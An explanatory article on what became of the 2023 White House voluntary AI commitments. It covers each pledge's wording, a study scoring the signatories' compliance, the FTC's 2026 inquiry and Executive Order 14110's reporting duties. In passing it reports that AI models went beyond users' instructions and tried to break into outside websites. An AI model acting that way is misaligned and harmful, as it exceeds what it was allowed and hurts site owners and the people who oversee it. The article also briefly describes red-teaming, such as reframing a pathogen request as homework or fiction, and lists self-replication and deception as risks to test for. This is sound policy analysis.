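# What became of the 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments in binding law

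## What did the companies promise in 2023?

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises that sixteen technology companies made to President Joe Biden's administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The companies promised to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, guard those models against theft, mark AI-generated pictures and sound, and publish what they knew about their systems' limits. They also made some vaguer promises, and faced no penalty for breaking any of them. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written binding rules on several of the same subjects. How much of the 2023 promises survives in those rules depends on how the promises were worded, which was firmly in a few places and very loosely in others.

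### How the promises came about

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility for what they were building. A further meeting on cybersecurity followed at the companies' request. On 21 July the White House announced the commitments in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By then officials had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, including those of Japan, Kenya and the UK, and were working on an executive order.

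The administration treated the pledges as a stopgap. The Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described them as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation in Congress. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR that the pledges were "just a start" and that the country needed legislation (*The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, Michigan Public, 2023). Anna Makanju, vice president of global affairs at OpenAI, one of the signatories, similarly offered the pledges in *Moving AI governance forward* as concrete practices for policymakers considering new laws.

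Some doubted that the pledges would speed up those laws. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that they fell well short of several bills then in draft and that politicians could use them as a reason to move slowly on tougher measures. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, left open whether the pledges would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

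Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. In its announcement the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024. By then Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which the White House described as building on the commitments.

### The eight promises

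The full July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Its list of commitments takes up about three pages, with a one-line title and a paragraph of detail for each pledge. The document has no test for whether a company has kept its word. To score the signatories' conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. Two of the researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each of the sixteen companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three quarters. They attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' ambiguous wording, and some to the uneven quality of the companies' own documents.

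Pledge 1 is the longest. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means that testers deliberately try to make a model do harm or reveal a dangerous ability. A tester with a biology degree might ask for help growing a pathogen and, if the model refuses, try again with the request dressed up as homework or fiction. The companies would use their own staff and independent experts, would do this for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope, and would give significant attention to five subjects:

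- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making weapons easier to design, acquire or use;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software;
- what happens when a model interacts with other systems and uses tools, including any capacity to control physical systems;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself ("self-replicate");
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

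Nuclear weapons are not on the list. The companies did not promise a particular amount of testing or name the outsiders who would do it. The one planned event Michigan Public cited was a public test of several companies' systems at the DEF CON hacking convention that August. A larger gap, which Ee and O'Brien noticed at once, is that no company promised to base any decision on the results. A company could red-team a model, learn that it helps people make weapons, release it anyway, and still have complied with the wording of pledge 1. The companies also did not promise to show outside experts the final version of a model rather than an earlier one that might change before release.

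The title of pledge 2, on sharing information, begins with "Work toward", and the rest of the pledge is similarly noncommittal. It covers sharing information between companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only definite act is to establish or join a forum for common safety standards. The forum "can" share news of emerging risks, but no company promised to tell the government anything specific by a specific date. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement. Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024, according to Wang and colleagues.

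Pledge 3 covers model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, out of reach of the developer's controls. The companies were unusually specific here. They promised to restrict the weights to people whose jobs require access, set up a program to detect insider threats (employees who might steal or leak), and store and handle the weights in a secure environment. But each company still sets its own standard. Its insider program only has to be consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those poorly could run an equally weak program.

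Pledge 3 also covers only weights that leave a company without its permission. Meta was publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant. The seven companies made no promise about when deliberate publication is acceptable. Ee and O'Brien found this unsurprising, given how much the companies' positions differed.

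In pledge 4, the companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find faults, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting flaws responsibly. The second option makes the pledge easy for a large software company to meet. No company committed to a size of reward, a deadline for repairs, or protection from lawsuits for researchers who probe a system uninvited. Wang and colleagues take the lack of legal protection seriously because researchers who fear reprisals may not report what they find.

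In Pledge 5, the companies promised to help people identify AI-generated audio and visual content through robust forms of watermarking, provenance data, or both. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as a pattern in an image's pixels that software can detect but a viewer cannot see. Provenance data is a record attached to the file that shows where it came from. Content Credentials, an industry standard that many of the signatories follow, is an example. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. Each company also promised a tool that people could use to check whether an item came from its own system.

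The watermarking pledge is fairly specific, as are its exceptions. It exempts content that nobody would mistake for reality and the default voices of AI assistants. It covers only sound and pictures, although Axios reported on the day of the announcement that the companies would mark text, and the fact sheet refers to AI-generated "content" in general. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that this left text-based disinformation untouched. The pledge applies to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system, but sets no deadline for developing one.

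In pledge 6, the companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model release within scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues note that this is the only pledge that gives the public a way to check on anything. The company decides which releases are "significant", and it may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. There are decent reasons for that exception, such as the danger of publishing a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company left something out for safety or for its own convenience.

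The last two pledges are much looser. In pledge 7 the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues called this pledge their clearest example of vagueness. Protecting children could mean stopping a model from producing sexual abuse material or watching how small children use a chatbot, which would require different work by different people. In pledge 8 the companies agreed to support the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They also agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. Almost any AI company could probably claim to be doing some of this already.

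### Which models the promises covered

Five of the pledges apply only to models or systems "within scope", and the White House defined that scope in two different ways. These pledges cover red-teaming, protecting model weights, bounties for finding flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reports.

The July version covered only generative models (models that produce text, images or other content) that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one had to exceed. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead compared a new model with the most advanced model of the company making the commitment.

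Amazon signed the July clause, which would not have covered a new Amazon model that was better than its own Titan but worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. Amazon could have released such a model without outside red-teaming or a public report. The September clause would have covered the same model, because it would have been better than Amazon's previous best. But that clause would not have covered a cheaper, slightly weaker version released afterward, however many people used it.

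The September clause is therefore wider in nearly every case, since a model more powerful than every rival's is also more powerful than its maker's earlier models. The exception, on a literal reading, arises because the September clause compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced". A company with a stronger model in-house could release a weaker one outside the clause, even if the weaker one outclassed everything on the market. Read literally, the July clause also left GPT-4's weights outside the detailed promises in pledge 3, because GPT-4 was not more powerful than itself. It is hard to believe anyone wanted this, since those weights were among the most valuable in the world at the time.

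Neither clause includes a way to measure "overall more powerful". A model can be better than another at writing code but worse at biology. Legislators who later had to make the same distinction mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can at least measure.

The September signatories got some softer wording, possibly in exchange for the wider scope. Their red-teaming had to address the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and the companies' contracts. The commitments also included a general acknowledgment that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, which was reasonable for a group that included a chip designer and a data-labeling firm. The White House announced Apple's signature in 2024 without specifying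 which scope clause applied to the company.

### How long the promises last

The July and September signatories said they intended the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in the preamble to the July text, and wrote that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow.

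So the pledges were supposed to be replaced by law, but the clause does not specify whether only a federal rule counts, or also a Californian statute or an EU regulation. It is also unclear whether the pledges lapse one at a time, so that a law on watermarks would end pledge 5 but not pledge 8. That is probably the sensible reading, because no single regulation was ever likely to cover both the security of model weights and cancer research, but the White House appointed no one to decide.

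President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the commitments. Some weeks later, Anthropic removed the 2023 pledges from its website without notice, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

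### Three kinds of legal duty

Lawmakers who want to turn a promise like pledge 3, on protecting weights, into law can make three quite different things of it.

A law can require a company to restrict access to its model weights, store them securely and run its insider-threat program. This is the closest legal equivalent of what the companies promised in 2023. It also forces lawmakers or regulators to decide how much security is enough, which the White House and the companies had avoided doing.

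A duty to disclose how a company protects its model weights is lighter than a duty to protect them. The company must tell the public or a government what it does, but its security doesn't have to meet any standard. A developer with poor security can comply by describing it accurately. Customers, investors and journalists may then press the developer to improve, though they may not read the disclosure.

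Under a duty to follow a published plan, the company must write and publish its own plan for securing the weights. Departing from the plan breaks the law, so the plan is much stronger than a pledge. But the company chooses what goes into it, and a careful lawyer will advise including as little as the law allows.

None of the eight pledges commits a company to following a safety plan. The closest is the promise in pledge 1 to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures. Such plans became a common industry promise later. Sixteen companies, several of them new to such pledges, signed a separate set of commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum regards safety frameworks as the core of that set, according to Wang and colleagues.

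California and New York now require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for handling catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025 and includes the protection of model weights, to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, remains voluntary, and Anthropic says the policy sometimes goes beyond or differs from the legal requirements.

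## Did the companies keep their promises, and could anyone make them?

By Wang and colleagues' count, the sixteen signatories had published evidence by the end of 2024 of keeping about half of what they promised. For the rest, a company may have broken its promise or kept it without publishing evidence, since only pledge 6 required public reporting. The White House did not set up a body to check compliance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, but it does not appear to have done so over the 2023 pledges.

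### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues based each of their 30 yes-or-no questions on a phrase in the White House text. Seven questions covered pledge 6, on public reports, and two covered pledge 4, on rewards for finding flaws. A company earned a point if its own publications showed that it had done what the phrase describes. The researchers counted documents available by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts, bug bounty terms and safety policies. They also queried Perplexity, an AI search engine, about every company on every question and checked the documents it found. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses so that each company would control its own score.

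The scoring was generous in that a company got credit for a helpful step even if its other practices worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its work with two child-safety organizations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It kept the point even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children in users' messages.

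The scoring was harsh in other respects. Either new bounties or an expanded bug bounty program would satisfy pledge 4. The researchers scored these separately, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which had each done one, got half marks for a promise they had arguably kept in full. Accepting either one would raise the average for pledge 4 from 34% to 50%. The researchers also looked at each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. But the July signatories had promised red-teaming and public reports only for models more powerful than the industry's best, and not every flagship necessarily qualified.

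### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, IBM 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The paper is inconsistent about the remaining two companies, Palantir and Scale AI. Both score 37% in the published text, but the full table of scores, in Wang and colleagues' longer preprint, gives Palantir 47% and Scale AI 40%. The published results section gives an average of 53.3% for all sixteen companies, which is correct only with the table's higher scores. The average is 54% in the published abstract and 52% in the preprint's abstract. The preprint's text, but not its table, also gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same score as OpenAI, 83%. These differences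 don't change the overall picture, but figures quoted from the study may vary depending on the version used.

The seven July signatories averaged 69% and the eight September signatories 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business fitted the pledges better. The gap was wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored below the September average, which suggests that signing early had little effect on the scores.

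A company also gets a point for something it would have done anyway. The researchers had no scores from before July 2023, so a high score is not evidence that the pledges changed a company's behavior. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did in response.

The averages by pledge, from the full table, vary much more than the overall figure suggests:

| Pledge | Questions | Average score | Companies with no points |
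|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| 2. Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| 6. Public reports | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The 92% score for marking content overstates how well the companies did, because half of the signatories made no models that produce sound or pictures and got full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, still the best result for any pledge, although Apple, one of the eight, scored zero. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind Content Credentials, so they were helping to write the standard that earned them their points.

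The scores for information sharing also make the companies' record look better than it was. All sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the separate point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

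Only the same two companies showed red-teaming that covered all the risks listed in pledge 1. Seven companies documented some internal red-teaming, and eight documented some external red-teaming. All sixteen publicly reported what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations. No company got the point in pledge 8 for helping citizens understand the technology, although that is probably one of the easiest promises to keep.

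The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the discrepancy over Palantir affects the average. The published abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The results section gives 22.9% but still counts eleven zeros and says that no company got full marks. The full table gives Palantir all three points, which leaves ten companies at zero and produces the 22.9% average. Most likely, the researchers rescored Palantir during revision and missed some of the sentences that depended on its score. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two points out of three. Anthropic disclosed an insider risk program, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

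### What a zero can and cannot show

A company could keep its weights on an isolated network, watch closely for employees who might steal them, and still score zero because it had published none of this. It might have a good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of its defenses would help a thief.

Wang and colleagues accept that full transparency about security could undermine it. But they argue that the companies made these promises in public and say they favor transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They add that for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published an adequate answer. The others could therefore probably say more without putting anything at risk.

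Confirming that an insider-threat program exists tells an attacker very little, which is a good argument for more disclosure. Ten companies scored zero because they published nothing that met the researchers' criteria. Those scores are not evidence of weak security, and how well the companies guard their model weights remains unknown.

A point may instead overstate what a company did, because it rests on the company's own account, and the researchers could not inspect servers or interview security teams. They did reject some claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce got no point for its bug bounty program because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems.

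### What journalists heard in 2024

For the first anniversary of the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one. All but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, rewarding outside testers and public reporting. The later scores largely agree with her findings.

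Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also written a year later, was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told the outlet that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programs of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's program excluded all problems with its models. Stein-Perlman thought even a program with many such exclusions arguably complied, because pledge 4 was so loosely worded.

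Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk that pledge 1 names. A Meta spokesperson said the company had no specific test for self-replication but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to it. The answer is reasonable from an engineer's point of view, but Meta was also admitting that it did not run a test for one of the listed risks.

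The assessments of OpenAI's bounties show how much a company's score depends on the assessor. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for pledge 4 a few months after Stein-Perlman criticized its bounties. OpenAI may have changed its program in between, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a looser standard. The pledge is too vague to settle which assessment was right.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Rushed testing would not have broken pledge 1, which sets no minimum amount of testing.

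### Do the companies still consider themselves bound?

Eight of the sixteen signatories have published accounts of how they were meeting the pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The dated accounts are from 2023 or 2024, when the Biden administration was still in office and could have questioned the companies about their compliance.

Wang and colleagues held up Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments as an example to the rest of the industry. The page listed every commitment the company had made, to the White House and others, beside the steps it had taken. Anthropic reportedly removed the 2023 pledges from its website in early 2025, but co-founder Jack Clark said the company would still honor them. That makes Anthropic the only signatory with a known public position since the change of government.

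No signatory is known to have formally withdrawn, but for most of them the only evidence that the pledges still stand is that nobody has said otherwise. A company that wanted to drop a pledge could also argue that it had expired, because the signatories promised to keep the pledges only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a pledge?

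Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. When the first signatures were announced in July 2023, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* pointed out that this ban could apply to a signatory that broke its word. The companies made the pledges publicly, and the FTC has treated broken public promises as violations before. The agency had also warned that it was watching what generative AI companies told the public.

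To prove deception under its long-standing policy, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people bought or how they used a product.

Most of the 2023 pledges would be poor evidence in an FTC case, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to "commit generally" to protecting children or to "work toward" sharing information. The promise of an insider-threat program for model weights is more concrete, because the program either exists or doesn't, but the FTC would still have to persuade a court that ordinary customers knew about the program and cared. The promise to publish reports on new models is probably a better candidate, since customers might read a report before relying on a model. The company could reply that the model was out of scope or that the promise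 had lapsed, though Clark's statement would make the second reply awkward for Anthropic.

Unlike academic researchers, the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents. It could find out in weeks whether a company that scored zero for protecting its model weights had neglected their security or just hadn't disclosed its security measures.

The FTC is not known to have accused any signatory of breaking a 2023 pledge, but it opened a wider inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. A senior official said the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The confirmation came after AI companies disclosed that their models had gone beyond users' instructions and tried to break into outside websites. The inquiry also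 covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency is seeking documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because a deception case depends on both what a company told people and what it did. A pledge that a company advertised to customers could in principle become part of such a case, but the published accounts of the demands don't mention the 2023 pledges.

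Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency sent similar demands to individuals at other AI companies but did not name them. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

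At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what enforcement might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). As of early December, it was not known to have made any finding public.

State governments can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also banned certain false safety statements by frontier developers, so the state can challenge those statements without relying on a general consumer protection law.

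## Which promises did Executive Order 14110 turn into duties?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first seven companies made their pledges. It turned parts of three pledges into duties to disclose. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government what they planned to train, how they protected their model weights (pledge 3) and what their red-teaming had found (pledge 1). These reports also made the vague promise to share information with governments (pledge 2) somewhat more specific. The order did not require companies to test their models, secure the weights or mark the output. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

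### What developers had to report

An executive order is an instruction to the government, so Biden had to impose duties on the companies through a department. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against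 dangerous requests, which was sensible because people often find ways around them.

A company had to report any current or planned training of such a model, including its physical and digital protections against tampering by sophisticated attackers. This went beyond the pledges, in which no company had promised to tell the government about a training run in advance.

The company also had to report who owned the model weights, who held them, and how it protected them. The order set no security standard, but the reports could have shown officials which developers were careless. Outsiders could not tell, because most of the signatories published so little about protecting their weights that Wang and colleagues gave them no points for it. The requirement to report who held the weights was also new, and the answers would have shown whether, for example, a business partner had a copy.

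Finally, the company had to report its red-teaming results and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's performance on the tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, was to produce guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of subjects.

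The order covered only testing that a developer "has conducted", so it did not require anyone to test. A developer that spent months testing its model and found that it gave useful help with growing a pathogen had to report that to the government, while a developer that did no testing on a similar model had no results to report. Both complied, and both could release their models the next day. In this respect the duty was weaker than pledge 1, in which the companies promised to do the testing. It also put a small burden on the careful developer that the careless one avoided, although a report with no test results would presumably have drawn some awkward questions.

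The statute behind section 4.2(a) lets the President collect information, so it would have been a poor basis for ordering a company to run tests. One could still argue that the order assumed testing would become compulsory in practice once NIST had published its guidance, because companies would then have to report the results of tests based on it.

The interim list of subjects follows pledge 1 closely, with some omissions:

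| Red-teaming subject in pledge 1 | What the order required companies to report |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Tests on biological weapons only |
| Cyber capabilities | Tests on finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them |
| Interaction with other systems and use of tools | Tests on using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
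| Self-replication | Tests on self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Nothing |

The duty leaves out bias, even though the order's definition of red-teaming lists "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws testers look for. Biden did not give a reason. The most likely one is that the duty rested on a national defense statute, and officials would have struggled to present biased chatbot outputs as a defense matter. That doesn't explain why the duty also dropped chemical and radiological weapons. The Department of Energy had separate instructions to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological and chemical threats, so the administration may have expected to examine some of those dangers itself.

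### Which models and computers counted

Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until it did, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models can be much smaller than a general chatbot and still contain a lot of information about pathogens, which is probably why the order set a separate threshold for them.

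Companies, other organizations and individuals that owned large computing clusters had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A cluster that performs exactly 10^20 operations per second, the threshold for clusters, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, the same run would take about 29 days. At full speed, the cluster would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

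A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed would have fallen outside the cluster duty but could still have trained a reportable model, reaching 10^26 operations in 116 days at full speed. A company that rented out a cluster above the threshold and never trained a model itself would have had to report only the cluster.

A computation threshold is easier to apply before training than the pledges' test of whether a model is "overall more powerful" than others. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it begins, as it must if the government wants advance notice, but nobody can measure in advance how good the finished model will be. However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, and a model trained just below the threshold may be about as capable as one just above it.

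The threshold was also very high for its time. In September 2024, Commerce stated that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Companies therefore had few if any finished models whose red-team results they had to report under the interim rules. At that stage, the government could learn mostly about plans, security and hardware.

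Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. None of the eight pledges had covered such reporting, and Biden relied on a different statute for it, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### Could Biden use a wartime law?

The legal basis for section 4.2(a) was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the President steer private industry for national defense, mainly by putting government contracts ahead of other orders or helping to finance production. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists vaccine contracts, munitions, clean energy and mining among the Act's recent uses.

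Section 705 of the Act lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. In 2003, Congress added that this authority includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

Unlike the 2023 pledges, section 705 is backed by penalties and court enforcement. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but the prison term might well worry an executive who decides to withhold a report. The government can also ask a court to enforce a demand, and a company that defies the court's order can be held in contempt.

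Section 705 also protects the companies that report. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its information unless the President determines that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same penalties as a company that willfully withholds it. Confidentiality makes sense for details of how a developer guards its weights, but it meant that the order did nothing for pledge 6, the promise of public reports. Customers and researchers could not compare what a company told Commerce with what it told them.

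Critics objected that Biden was stretching an emergency power. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as one of the most common complaints about the order, especially among prominent Republicans. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the government should not use the Defense Production Act outside emergencies for purposes with no direct connection to defense production.

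This worry dates back to at least 1992, when President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA and then remarked that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of the Americans who owned and worked in them. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) similarly argues that presidents of both parties have turned the whole Act from a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention by continually widening the meaning of national defense.

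Bullock replies that the DPA's text allows the reporting duty. The act is not confined to emergencies or weapons production, and nothing in section 705 prevents a survey from continuing indefinitely. Congress also widened the definition of national defense to include subjects such as homeland security and critical infrastructure. He quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would cause controversy but considered the section clearly written and the authority strong. Bullock concludes that critics could reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal.

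Bullock's argument from the text is good, particularly because Congress left so much to the President's discretion. His examples of past practice are less helpful. He mentions that presidents used the DPA to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese investors from acquiring stakes in US semiconductor companies. Neither case depended on the section 705 power to demand information, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the review of foreign investments is generally considered separate from the DPA. The government's 1994 assessment of the AI industry, which he also mentions, is a closer precedent. But that was a single study, and he acknowledges that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys.

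Before the government uses section 705, the statute also requires a competent authority to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A single survey with a fixed list of questions easily meets these requirements, but they might have caused trouble for a permanent program with room for new questions.

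The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that ran the program, tried to connect each kind of report to defense. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that military equipment, spy satellites and cybersecurity software would increasingly rely on advanced models, so the government needed to know how many US companies could supply such models, whether the models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS said the government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use the models to build weapons. This argument is plausible, though it treats safety testing somewhat like quality control for military suppliers.

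Bullock thought any lawsuit would probably have to come from a developer with a duty to report, and none seemed interested in bringing one. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

A future president who wanted reports from AI developers could probably try using the Defense Production Act (DPA) again, without a new statute. As of August 2026, most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on 30 September, and a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service. But under section 705, the power to demand information continues for two years after the Act ends. Trump has also been willing to use the DPA, including in an October 2026 effort to increase gas and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

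### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. These companies were legally required to answer, so for them at least part of the pledges had become law just over six months after the July announcement.

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", but the survey happened only once. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly, with a month for public comments. Companies would have to email BIS on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October about any reportable training run or cluster planned for the next six months.

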